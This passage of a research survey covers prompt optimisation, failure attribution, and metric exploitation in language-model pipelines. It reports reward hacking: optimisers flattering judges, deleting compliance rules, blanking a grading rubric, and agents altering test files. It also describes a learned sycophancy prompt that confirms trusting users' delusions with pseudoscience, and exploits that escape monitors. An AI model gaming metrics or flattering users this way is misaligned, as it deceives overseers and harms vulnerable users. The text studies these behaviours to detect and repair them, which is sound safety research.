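*DataTrace* (2026) found that agents looking for the source of faults in data searched in the right direction but typically stopped about one link short of the cause. On the Madeira question, that would mean blaming the summary instead of the query. Following links backwards should help with this mistake. Prompt search has an advantage here because ordinary code determines which module feeds which, so the software can supply the graph and a model doesn't have to reconstruct it.

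Another approach is to check each module separately. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, in which a language model writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. The system tests every step against them and passes the results to a judge. For the question-answering program, one constraint might be that the query names the place the question asks about, and another that the summary contains only figures from the retrieved documents. The Madeira run breaks the first and satisfies the second, which suggests that the query module failed. The method depends on the model writing the right constraints, and a model that fails to infer that the query should name the wider region won't write the one needed here.

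Sub-scores turn such checks into numbers. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives every step a reward and identifies the step with the lowest reward as the error. This takes little compute, but the lowest reward may go to the most visible symptom instead of the cause. For example, a summary with the wrong population could easily look worse than a slightly narrow query, even if the query caused the mistake.

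### A counterfactual rerun with one part changed

All these methods infer the cause from a record of what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a log can't show whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the run to an earlier point, change one thing and continue from there.

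Suppose a developer does this with the Madeira question, running the program ten times under each condition because its answers vary:

| What the developer changes | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The query, which now asks for the population of the Madeira archipelago | 7 |
| The summary, which now contains the right population | 9 |

Correcting the query adds six correct answers, so the query was a cause of the failure. Correcting the summary adds eight, but that doesn't mean the summary module caused most of the failures. The answer module receives the summary but not the query, so a correct summary also compensates for a bad search. A fair test of the summary module starts with a good query. Seven answers are then correct, compared with nine when the summary is also corrected, so the summary module accounts for about two failures. The answer module accounts for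 the remaining one. Definitions of the decisive error therefore specify the earliest step whose correction would repair the run.

The repetitions are necessary because, if the unchanged program succeeded 30% of the time, a useless change would still produce at least two successes in three runs about 22% of the time. Someone also has to supply the corrected query, and if the correction is poor, the rerun will fail even if the diagnosis was right.

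DoVer automates the procedure. A model suspects a step and rewrites the plan or instruction at that point, and the system then continues from there three times. Ma, Zhang and colleagues count the diagnosis as validated if at least two runs succeed. They count it as refuted if, in at least two runs, the agents carried out the change but made little progress. Across three sets of questions, they tested 234 diagnoses:

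| Outcome | Diagnoses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 49 | 21% |
| Partially validated | 16 | 7% |
| Refuted | 46 | 20% |
| Inconclusive | 123 | 53% |

Nearly as many diagnoses failed the test as passed it. In one refuted case, the model had blamed a web-browsing agent for not finding a file that the agent had already opened. Many tests were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the change, for instance because they had no tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page. The criteria include no comparison with unedited reruns, so luck may explain some of the validated cases. Ma, Zhang and colleagues also found that several changes could each repair the same run, so a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify a single cause.

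A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's environment at 24 points and restored five copies from each. Copies from the same point always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases, or 20 when tools failed at random more often. The saved state had left out the program's position in its stream of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. Developers who use a model through a provider may be unable to control its randomness this way, and would then have to compare averages over repeated runs.

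The coding agent in Lee and colleagues' *Meta-Harness* ran an informal version of this experiment when it tested its code repairs without the prompt changes it suspected were at fault. GEPA's acceptance test is also a kind of counterfactual rerun, because it runs the program on the same questions with one prompt changed. But it tests the diagnosis and the rewrite together, so a failure doesn't show which was wrong.

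### What a wrong diagnosis costs

An acceptance test can reject an edit that was based on a wrong diagnosis, but the attempt still uses rollouts, and the number depends on the test. Suppose one of three modules is faulty. An edit to that module passes the test half the time and is useful whenever it passes, while edits to the other two modules do nothing. Suppose also that, as in GEPA's runs on HotpotQA, testing a proposal takes six rollouts and validating an accepted one takes 300 more.

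A useless edit can never raise the score if the program always gives the same answer to the same question. But if every answer is a coin flip, a useless edit raises the total score on a set of three questions about a third of the time. The table shows the expected cost of getting one useful edit accepted.

| How often the critic picks the faulty module | Proposals | Rollouts if useless edits never pass | Rollouts if a third of them pass |
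|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 312 | 312 |
| 71% of the time | 2.8 | 317 | 399 |
| One time in three | 6 | 336 | 736 |

The middle row uses the best agent accuracy that Bakish and colleagues measured on the algorithm-built teams, and the bottom row is equivalent to GEPA's rotation of modules. A critic that does no better than chance adds only 24 rollouts when the acceptance test is reliable, but it more than doubles the number of rollouts when the test is noisy, because useless edits keep reaching full validation.

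The same arithmetic can be used to decide when a counterfactual rerun is worth doing. The 30 runs in the Madeira example are more than the 24 rollouts they could save with a reliable test, but with the noisy test, a correct result could save 424 rollouts.

These figures assume that the critic's guesses are independent. A critic that repeats itself, as GPT-4 did for Ma, Wang and colleagues, could waste the whole budget on the wrong module if it chose which prompt to edit. GEPA avoids this risk by rotating through the modules. An optimiser could also combine the two approaches, editing the module the critic names when the critic is confident and rotating otherwise. *DataTrace* gives this idea some support, because GPT-5 Mini declined to name a cause in 60% of cases but was exactly right in 88% of the rest.

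A wrong diagnosis is most dangerous when nothing filters the edits, as in OptoPrime and in Singh and colleagues' coding agent, because it can then go straight into the final prompt. Even an acceptance test will accept an edit based on a false diagnosis if the edit raises the score, as happened with the Web of Lies rule.

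## Evidence on whether written feedback reduces metric exploitation

The acceptance test kept the Web of Lies rule, which was based on a false diagnosis, because the rule raised the score. For the same reason, it would keep an edit that exploits a flaw in the metric. Written feedback acts earlier, when the optimiser decides which edits to propose. It could make exploits more or less common among those proposals, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

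### What a critique can reveal

The relaxed version of exact match gives a score of 1 to any reply containing the right answer. For example, under one prompt the answer module might give a single figure and be right on two questions out of three. Under another, it might list every figure in the summary and score 1 on all three. An optimiser given only the scores has no basis for choosing the first prompt.

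*Textual Self-attention Network* (2025) argues that a single number leaves out much of what people want, and that capable models learn to raise it with outputs that are only superficially appealing. A critic giving written feedback could object, for example, that the user asked for one population and got nine. Such feedback can convey the intention behind a metric, so that the optimiser pursues the task itself.

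Written feedback often describes how the scorer works, which can make the metric easier to exploit. Suppose a reply lists nine figures, one of which is the reference answer. The comment "Correct: the reply contains the reference answer" is true, but it reveals that containing the answer is enough. An optimiser given only scores would have to discover that by trial and error. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tests whether medical grading rubrics can be exploited by a model that has read them. This adversary model may not do any clinical work, and its answer competes with an honest one from a model that never saw the rubric. If the adversary wins, the rubric rewards knowledge of the scorer more than knowledge of medicine.

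Which effect is stronger probably depends on where the feedback comes from. Messages from the metric's code describe the scorer, while a person's comments usually describe what that person wanted. A model critic can do either, depending on its prompt.

The acceptance test still uses only the score. If the optimiser responded to the critic's objection by changing the prompt to ask for a single figure, the new prompt would score two thirds, and the loop would keep the list-making prompt because it has a perfect score. Good feedback can make an exploit less likely to appear, but it doesn't stop the loop from keeping one that scores higher.

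### Added restrictions in PrefPO and TextGrad

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) reports how often two optimisers wrote prompts that game their criteria. Both optimisers use written feedback, so the comparison can't show whether written feedback leads to less gaming than a single score.

The experiment compared two prompt optimisers, PrefPO and TextGrad, on 148 requests with formal criteria, such as a word limit, that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each optimiser rewrote the requests to make GPT-4o's responses meet the criteria more reliably. In PrefPO, a model compares the outputs of two prompts, picks the better one and explains its choice. The optimiser model then rewrites the losing prompt. TextGrad repeatedly revises a single prompt. GPT-5 wrote the feedback and the edits for both.

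Another model, GPT-4.1, then flagged every prompt that imposed restrictions beyond the criteria.

| Optimiser | Prompts flagged | Prompts that passed all 20 test runs | Average length, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 times |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 times |
| PrefPO with an instruction to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 times |

GPT-4.1 also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimiser had changed. Singhal and colleagues therefore advise relying more on the differences between the rates than on the rates themselves.

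The behaviour that Singhal and colleagues call hacking is milder than the list of nine figures makes it seem. One flagged prompt changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". A response with 65 sentences still meets the original requirement, so this is more a safety margin than an exploit. Some of the restrictions could still make responses worse. TextGrad wrote a 4,002-character prompt to make sure that a poem ended with a required phrase. The prompt banned apostrophes, quotation marks and accented letters from the whole poem. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions lower the quality of responses, but they didn't measure this effect.

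Prompt length may explain part of the difference. GPT-4.1 had to check every line for added restrictions, and a prompt 15 times as long as the original has more lines that it could flag. GPT-4.1 was consistent, with its three votes on each prompt usually unanimous, but no person checked whether its flags were correct.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparing two outputs is easier than scoring one, which may lead to more cautious edits. They also point out that restrictions have fewer chances to build up when the optimiser rewrites only the losing prompt, which is a feature of the search rather than the feedback. Only the minimal-changes version isolates a single factor, the editing instruction. It had nine fewer flagged prompts than ordinary PrefPO, a difference that could easily be chance, and ten fewer prompts that passed all 20 runs.

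### Written feedback for the grader

Ye and Benton (2026) made the closest comparison of feedback with and without words in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, though they trained weights instead of searching for prompts. They taught Qwen3 8B to write short stories. Having an expert judge every story would cost too much, so a second model based on Qwen3 8B, the proxy, graded the stories during training. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert and gave a limited number of stories detailed comments and a score out of 100.

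Training against a proxy works until the story writer starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes. The proxy's ratings then rise while the expert's fall, which is called over-optimisation. Ye and Benton periodically collected new expert grades for the current stories and updated the proxy.

One version of the proxy learned to reproduce the expert's comments along with the score. Another was trained on the same number of gradings but learned only to predict the score. With the score-only proxy, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps in every round. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again. The proxy that learned from the comments held up much better in rounds of 800 steps. With this proxy, the stories improved by about 39 points, as much as when the expert graded every story.

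The comments seem to have contained nearly all the useful information. In a smaller experiment that started with 3,000 gradings, a proxy that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that learned from both the comments and the scores.

In all these versions, the story writer received only a score. The expert comments went to the grader and made that score harder to exploit. The result therefore supports using expert comments to repair a metric, but it doesn't show that an optimiser that reads comments is less likely to exploit a fixed metric.

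Some of the effect could also arise because only the proxy trained on full gradings writes out its reasons before it gives a score. Giving reasons first can improve scoring by itself. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge of code quality matched the reference ratings on 23 of 54 projects when it gave the score first, and on 28 when it had to explain first, with the same grading rubric.

Comments also helped less when they were only used in the proxy's prompt. Ye and Benton turned the comments into written rubrics, which recovered up to 35% of the possible improvement in the stories. Revising the rubrics later added little. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments, these rubrics did no better than the proxy's original prompt.

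Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and tested the score-only proxy only on stories. Their expert was a language model whose scores for the same text varied by 4 or 5 points. It may still be more consistent than a person, and it may have flaws that the story writer could learn to exploit.

### The missing experiment on prompts

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing how often the same prompt optimiser exploits its metric with and without written feedback. Ye and Benton tried a reflective prompt optimiser with expert feedback. It produced no improvement in the stories and a quarter of the possible improvement in the research plans, but they didn't report whether it exploited its metric.

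Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Lumer and colleagues in which separate feedback on each dimension of quality transferred better than single scores when the judge was noisy. Noise is a milder problem than exploitation, because random errors don't consistently reward the same bad behaviour.

Loophole experiments by Liu, Mou and colleagues provide weak evidence against the opposing argument that written feedback could point a model towards exploits. One of their methods gave the model a written rule against each loophole it had already used, which could have pointed it towards the remaining ones. In the settings based on real regulations, this method found fewer of the known loopholes than plain sampling without such rules. But only one of the two methods had the model work in rounds, which could also explain the difference, and a list of bans may not have the same effect as a critique.

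To test both arguments, an experimenter could plant a known flaw in a metric, such as the relaxed match, and run one optimiser with three kinds of feedback:

- the score alone
- the score and comments on what the user needed
- the score and an explanation of how the metric reached it.

People who knew the real task would then judge the outputs. If feedback conveys the intention, comments about the user's needs should lead to fewer exploits than the score alone. Feedback could also reveal the metric's flaw, in which case explanations of the metric should lead to more exploits than the score alone.

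### Higher scores without better work

So far, the evidence on prompts is mostly individual cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes Wahi's experience of running prompt search in production for several months, mainly on legal and commercial documents. In this system, a critic model reads the failed cases with their verdicts and writes a diagnosis, and a second model edits the prompt, so the optimiser has plenty of written feedback.

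In one group of tasks, a program had to find contract clauses that broke a policy and explain why. A judge model compared each explanation with a human reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain stock terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the program's precision in finding the clauses did not change.

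The feedback didn't prevent this exploit, but this example doesn't establish whether the feedback contributed to it. The record of edits had not indicated which terms the judge favoured, and Wahi ran no version with scores alone. The figures come from single runs on small sets of cases. No single test suite is the right size to produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases.

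In another incident, a data bug labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked its compulsory tax clauses. The program correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Wrong labels did much less damage in the experiments of Melcer and colleagues. Most of those labels were arbitrary, whereas the bug always labelled faulty contracts as compliant, and an optimiser can easily fit that pattern by changing the prompt so that the program reports fewer faults.

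Detailed feedback does not prevent exploitation in code either. In an early study included in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents repeatedly improve programs using feedback from running them. In 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench (code for graphics processors) and 46.8% on ALE-Bench (algorithms), the score rose without any gain on the real task. The study had no comparison group that received only scores, so it is unclear whether the feedback made exploitation more or less common.

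Developers could try to prevent metric exploitation by rewarding good critiques, but that reward is itself a metric with flaws. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a grader to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward measured how many of the human reviewers' points the critiques covered, the grader wrote too many critiques. A reward that also penalised surplus points worked for longer, but the grader eventually began to repeat identical critiques. In both cases, the reward rose while the grader got worse at grading.

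An older experiment shows how a judge's own comments can distort its ratings. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model commented on an essay and rated it, another copy revised it, and they repeated this five times. With GPT-3.5, the judge's ratings rose and then levelled off at a high value, while human ratings stagnated and fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation.

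Another copy of GPT-3.5 rated the same essays without seeing the conversation, and its ratings stayed close to the human ones. A general bias in how GPT-3.5 rates essays therefore can't explain the inflation, which came from the exchange between judge and author. The judge may have given higher ratings because the author followed its advice. The gap between judge and human ratings was no longer significant when the judge and the author saw different numbers of earlier rounds, and it was smaller with GPT-4.

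Pan and colleagues studied essay revision rather than prompt optimisation, and their author model always received both comments and scores. Their results show that ratings can be inflated even when the model receives written feedback, but they don't show what would have happened without the comments. Both models are several generations old.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) that tampering with feedback scores can also steer an optimiser towards harmful prompts. They did not tamper with written critiques.

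### Exploits through weights, selection and prompts

Wahi later developed a framework for comparing three ways to raise a score: training a model's weights, sampling many outputs and returning the one that scores best, and changing the prompt. Each of them changes how likely the model is to produce each possible output. Call the resulting behaviour $\pi$, its average score $\hat{J}(\pi)$ and its true quality $J(\pi)$. The amount by which the metric overrates it is

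$$g(\pi)=\hat{J}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

A method that changes the behaviour more does not necessarily exploit the metric more. Wahi measures the size of the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $d$, which is zero if the new behaviour is the same as the old and grows as the two differ more. The table adapts an example from the paper. The answer module gives three kinds of reply, all equally useless, but the metric wrongly gives full marks to one of them, the list of every figure.

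| Behaviour | Refusals | Lists | Wrong single figures | Distance from the start | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0.33 |
| After a large change | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| After a small change | 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The large change moves away from the flaw and the small one moves towards it, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Size does set a limit on how much worse the overrating can get:

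$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)| \leq M\sqrt{d/2},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the behaviour at the start and $M$ is the range of the metric's errors, which is 1 here. The small change could have added at most 0.08 to the overrating, and it added 0.07. The large change could have added 0.37 but reduced the overrating by 0.18.

This limit applies to changes in behaviour, not wording. "List every figure in the summary" is six words, but it could turn nearly every reply into a list, while a long paragraph about tone might change almost nothing. Developers sometimes cap the number of edits or examples an optimiser may add at each step. The cap restricts how much text from the training cases can get into the prompt, but not how much the behaviour can change, and many small edits can add up.

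Wahi also analysed a model with five possible outputs. Weight training could change their probabilities freely, while the prompt could shift them only in one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. The table shows true quality, from 0 to 1, for each method at the strongest pressure in the example. The weight-training and sampling figures in the bottom row follow from the paper's probabilities and formulas.

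| Where the metric's flaw lies | At the start | Weight training | Best of 4,096 samples | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It overrates rare outputs | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| It overrates the most common output | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

When the flaw concerned rare outputs, the prompt's limited reach protected against exploitation. The more powerful methods improved the outputs at first, to a quality of nearly 0.7, and then overshot. When the flaw concerned something the model already did half the time, the prompt needed only a modest shift to exploit it and ended up far worse than it began. The probabilities are invented and no language model was used, so the figures can't show how the three methods would rank in practice.

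Written feedback can affect only which exploits a search finds. The same exploits remain possible because the available prompts and the metric that scores them don't change. Any protection feedback gives could therefore wear off in a long search, since an optimiser that makes enough proposals will probably find the exploit anyway.

### Held-out measures and human review

Since it isn't clear whether written feedback reduces exploitation, developers need checks that don't depend on it, the most basic being a measure withheld from the optimiser. Wahi separates testing with new questions, which reveals whether a prompt has memorised the old ones, from testing with a new evaluator, which can reveal whether a prompt scores well only with the first. In the contract case, the separate measure of precision showed that the 80.0% pass rate was meaningless.

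The optimiser shouldn't receive any details from these measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system in which the models that write diagnoses and edits receive only training cases, and the software takes only a pass rate from the held-out cases. Even a pass rate leaks information if the developers use it repeatedly to choose prompts, so Wahi recommends a final set of cases that nobody uses during development.

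Held-out sets also have to be large enough to distinguish a real gain from chance. On the largest suite, an optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this unlikely to be a coincidence, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. Most of the other held-out sets had between four and eight cases.

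A test suite can easily include a planted case that a program can pass only by cheating. One contract suite contained such a case by accident, because its answer key listed an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Programs that had found stored answer files passed all 47 cases, including this one, but the pass rate without access to those files was 68.1%. A perfect score on a suite with a planted case is therefore a reason to investigate. This check detects leaked answers, but not prompts that flatter the judge.

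Human review should cover the program's outputs as well as its prompt. An exploit is sometimes visible in the prompt, but the effect of an edit is often hard to predict from its text. In Wahi's system, a reviewing model read each edit before the software applied it, and it approved six that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The software could reverse these edits because they lowered the score. An edit that improves the score without improving the program is harder to detect. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, the software recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The acceptance test selected this version as the best, and the cause was found only when a person audited it.

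Reviewers should read the outputs without seeing the judge's comments, the scores or earlier versions. Pan and colleagues collected their human ratings this way, and the copy of GPT-3.5 that worked under similar conditions was the one that agreed with the human raters. The number of outputs to read depends on how common exploits are. If 10% of outputs contain an exploit, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 2% do, the chance falls to 45%, and reaching 95% requires about 150 outputs. It makes sense to read extra cases where the score rose sharply or where two evaluators disagree.

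The review also has to happen during the search, since a prompt can improve for a while before it starts to exploit the metric. In part of their work, Ye and Benton collected about 100 fresh expert gradings every 50 training steps and updated the proxy when the expert's ratings had clearly fallen. They did this partly because they found over-optimisation difficult to reverse in a trained model. Reversing it is easier with prompts, because developers can return to the last version that people also rated as an improvement and repair the metric before continuing.

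## Experiments on reading exploits in the optimised prompt

Prompt search can make an exploit easy to find even when it fails to prevent it. If the optimised prompt makes the answer module list every figure in the summary, it will probably contain an instruction to do so, which a developer can read and delete. Reinforcement learning can teach the module the same exploit, but the behaviour is then spread across the model's weights, where nobody can read it.

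Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether exploits can be read in the optimised prompt. They ran GEPA and reinforcement learning with the same flawed rewards, then compared how clearly the results of each revealed the learned exploits.

### Three deliberately flawed rewards

| Setting | Task | Flaw in the reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Half the questions contain a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favours that answer | Follow the hint if there is one |
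| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to users with false or speculative beliefs | The reward favours agreement with users who trust AI uncritically | Work out who is trusting, and confirm what they believe |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, then criticise the result | The grader reads the self-criticism | Insist that every link is sound |

In Hinted MMLU, one kind of hint is a fake Python script that appears to grade the reply against a particular answer. In Targeted Sycophancy, the task model can read "memories" of a user's past conversations, which show whether that user checks advice with professionals or follows it without question. In the third setting, a typical word chain is ROCK, ROLL, DICE, from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". If the model admits that a link is weak, the grader may reject it, so the reward encourages overconfidence.

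GEPA learned the exploits in all three settings, although its optimiser model reflects in writing on what it reads. This is only modest evidence about whether written reflection can prevent exploits. In the first two settings, the reward directly favours the bad behaviour, so GEPA could avoid the exploit only by accepting a lower score. Biddulph and Carroll also describe the optimiser model's input as examples, responses and reward values, so it apparently received no written criticism, such as a comment that a frightened user needed the truth. Comments about what users need might have worked better.

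### Reading the prompt and reading the reasoning

Developers often look for exploits in a trained model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But models trained by reinforcement learning can exploit a reward without revealing it in their reasoning, as Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. To address this, they add a stage before reinforcement learning that trains the model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt has influenced its answer.

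Biddulph and Carroll list several reasons why a model's reasoning can be uninformative. Some models answer without writing any. A model may not need to write out a decision it can make in a single pass through its network, such as whether to agree with a user. Exploits in programming tasks are usually easier to detect because they take planning. All three flawed rewards allow exploits that need no written reasoning, so the settings favour reading the prompt over reading the reasoning.

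Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA with reinforcement learning across a range of exploitation rates. They checked whether the optimised prompt described the exploit in GEPA and whether the chain of thought mentioned it in reinforcement learning. In all three settings, a significant majority of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit, while models trained by reinforcement learning that exploited the reward about as often mentioned it less consistently.

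One prompt from Targeted Sycophancy set out the whole procedure. It instructed the task model to scan the memories for signs of trust or scepticism. The model was to deny a sceptic's suspicion and cite psychology or stress, but confirm a believer's suspicion and cite covert surveillance or quantum mechanics. The trained models only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't share a user's delusion, and very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to trust. GEPA's prompts also made the reasoning more revealing, probably because a model following a written rule can refer to it.

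The two checks differ because a prompt is one document, while a trained model produces new reasoning for every conversation. If the model mentions its exploit in 5% of conversations, a developer who reads 60 conversations has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That would be enough to discover the exploit, but not to catch every instance of it.

Reading the prompt has a bigger advantage over reading conversations when the exploit concerns a rare input. If the exploit appears in one conversation in 10,000, a developer would have to read about 30,000 conversations for the same 95% chance of finding it, even if the reasoning always reveals it. An instruction for that case would be visible in the prompt before anyone used the program, provided the search had included the case and the optimiser model had written the instruction down.

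Exploits are harder to spot in a long prompt. The sycophancy prompt also contained rules about bold type, tone, greetings and paragraph order, which had little to do with the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that automatically shortens a prompt by removing instructions that don't contribute to the reward. The shortened version kept little more than the test for trust and the two ways of replying. Developers who read the short version should also deploy it, because a removed instruction that had no effect on the training examples may still matter on other inputs.

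### Sanitisation

Biddulph and Carroll use "sanitisation" to mean removing exploitative instructions from a prompt. In their experiments a language model edited the prompts, but they think a person could do it, since each search produces only one prompt to inspect. The table shows the effect of sanitisation on the shortened sycophancy prompt.

| Part of the prompt | After sanitisation |
|---|---|
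| Scan the memories to classify the user as a sceptic or a believer | Removed |
| For sceptics, say there is no scientific evidence, and cite psychology or stress | Kept, but for all users |
| For believers, confirm the belief and cite surveillance or quantum mechanics | Removed |
| Give professional-sounding advice that fits the chosen version of reality | Kept, without the reference to a chosen reality |

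Sanitisation generally lowered the exploitation rate and the flawed reward, and raised the true reward, which measures what the researchers wanted. Besides exploits, the prompts contained useful instructions, such as how to find the best answer or structure a reply. Going back to the starting prompt would have removed these instructions along with the exploits.

Sanitising the prompt lowers the flawed reward, so an acceptance test that uses this reward would reject the sanitised prompt. Sanitisation therefore has to come after the search. If the search then continues with the same metric, it will probably find the exploit again. For a lasting repair, developers have to change the metric, and they can learn how from the optimised prompt. In Hinted MMLU, they could use it to discover accidental hints in the training data. In Word Chain, they could learn from it that the software should remove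 the model's commentary before passing the reply to the grader.

Biddulph and Carroll could measure true performance because they had designed the flaws. A developer who doesn't know that a metric is flawed can't do this, and whoever sanitises the prompt has to recognise an exploit from its wording. The instruction "Confirm the beliefs of trusting users" is plainly wrong, but the Web of Lies rule that the puzzles always have definitive answers looks like ordinary advice to anyone who hasn't checked the puzzles.

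### Exploits that survive the edit

In a few cases, the language model removed the main description of the exploit but left other instructions that indirectly caused it. The exploitation rate still fell, but not to zero. Biddulph and Carroll give three examples:

- A prompt can contain sample replies that show the exploit without describing it.
- In Hinted MMLU, a prompt described the task model as a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script. This made it copy the answer from the fake script more often.
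- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

The last two are readable, but their effects are hard to predict from the wording alone. By Wahi's account, inspection works best for copied examples, instructions about external tools and changes to the required output format. The effect of other instructions can vary with the input. A mistake in a stored prompt also spreads further than one in a single conversation, because the program applies the prompt to every later input. Developers therefore need to read a sanitised prompt and also test it on inputs that used to trigger the exploit.

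If a model read each new prompt during the search and rejected any that described an exploit, the search could favour prompts that cause the exploit without describing it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found a similar effect when training weights. In one of its toy settings, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and on half of the prompts each word such as "indeed" or "exactly" added 0.1. A monitor could detect only some of the exploitation. Penalising or discarding the outputs it flagged left little exploitation that it could detect, but a great deal that it couldn't.

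The paper's own method, GRAFT, instead uses the monitor to direct what the model learns from exploitation into a separate set of added weights, which developers remove after training. Across six toy settings with a 135-million-parameter model, GRAFT reduced exploitation more than any other method tested and preserved the improvement on the real task. Developers can therefore sometimes remove exploits from weights, but this method needs a monitor that can recognise at least some of them during training. In an optimised prompt, developers can look for exploits after the search, even ones they did not anticipate.

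*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an exploit that models learned in their weights but used mostly when the prompt contained a particular sentence. The models had to write an arithmetic expression but could cheat by changing the file that tested it. The researchers used inoculation prompting, adding a sentence about making the test pass during training, and the models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time. Removing the sentence after training almost eliminated the exploitation in both Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. Sanitisation had a similar result, but here the researchers wrote the sentence themselves, so they had to know about the loophole in advance. GEPA's optimiser model found the exploits and wrote them down without such help.

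### Behaviour that never reaches the prompt

An optimised prompt reveals an exploit only if the search added an instruction for it. If the task model already exploits the metric under its starting prompt, the optimiser model doesn't need to add one. This happened in an early version of Word Chain, whose prompt asked the model to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The model often wrote no criticism even before optimisation, so GEPA had nothing to add. Biddulph and Carroll solved this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The model then criticised its phrases from the start, so GEPA could reduce the criticism only by adding an instruction.

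An optimised prompt that contains no exploit is therefore weak evidence that the program has none. In the question-answering program, if the answer module already listed every figure, it would get full marks on the relaxed metric from the start and the prompt would never change. Developers can check for this by reading the starting prompt's outputs before the search begins.

Prompt search can also miss exploits that reinforcement learning would find. In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as high a reward as reinforcement learning did. Because the rewards were flawed, a lower reward doesn't necessarily mean worse work. The gap is more of a problem for developers who use prompt search to inspect a reward before training a model on it, since training may find a strategy that the search missed. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words.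 They also point out that GEPA makes a few large changes, while reinforcement learning makes many small ones.

### Examples from a trained model

To narrow this gap, Biddulph and Carroll trained a teacher model on the same task by reinforcement learning, then showed its responses to GEPA's optimiser model. This teacher performs the task, unlike the one in Chang and Chen's method, which writes the prompts. The examples improved GEPA's results even when they left out the teacher's chain of thought. The method could therefore work with a teacher that writes no reasoning or whose reasoning nobody can follow.

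This suggests that developers could investigate a model they have already trained by showing its responses to a prompt optimiser and reading the resulting prompt as a description of what the model learned. Such a description might cover more than the exploit. In the sycophancy setting, prompts also often included advice that sceptical users see a mental health professional. This matched a real criterion in the reward, which required replies to those users to suggest talking to a human.

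But the description could be wrong. A prompt can reproduce a model's behaviour on the training examples through a different rule, and the two would then diverge on new inputs. A prompt that earns only part of the teacher's reward has also left out some of what the teacher learned, possibly an exploit. To check the description, developers could compare the prompted model with the teacher on inputs the search didn't use, and repeat the search to see whether it gives the same explanation.

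### Written feedback or storage as text

Biddulph and Carroll call methods that store what they learn in a form people can read "legible learning". Their experiment compares one such method with one that stores what it learns in weights. It doesn't compare written feedback with scores, and prompt search driven only by scores also stores its results as text. Other methods help to separate the effect of written feedback from the effect of storing results as text.

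| Method | What guides the changes | What it changes | Can people read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Scores | Weights | No |
| Text2Grad | Written critiques, converted into rewards for individual tokens | Weights | No |
| OPRO | Earlier prompts and their scores | A prompt, written by a language model | Yes |
| Meta-Harness, version with scores and code only | Earlier code and its scores | Code, written by a language model | Yes |
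| GEPA, in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment | Examples, responses and rewards | A prompt, written by a language model | Yes |
| GCG | Numerical gradients | A prompt, built by swapping tokens | Often not |

Written feedback is neither necessary nor sufficient for a readable result. Text2Grad starts from written critiques but produces weights that nobody can read. OPRO produces instructions in ordinary English without using critiques. When Lee and colleagues restricted Meta-Harness to scores and code, it also produced programs that a developer could read.

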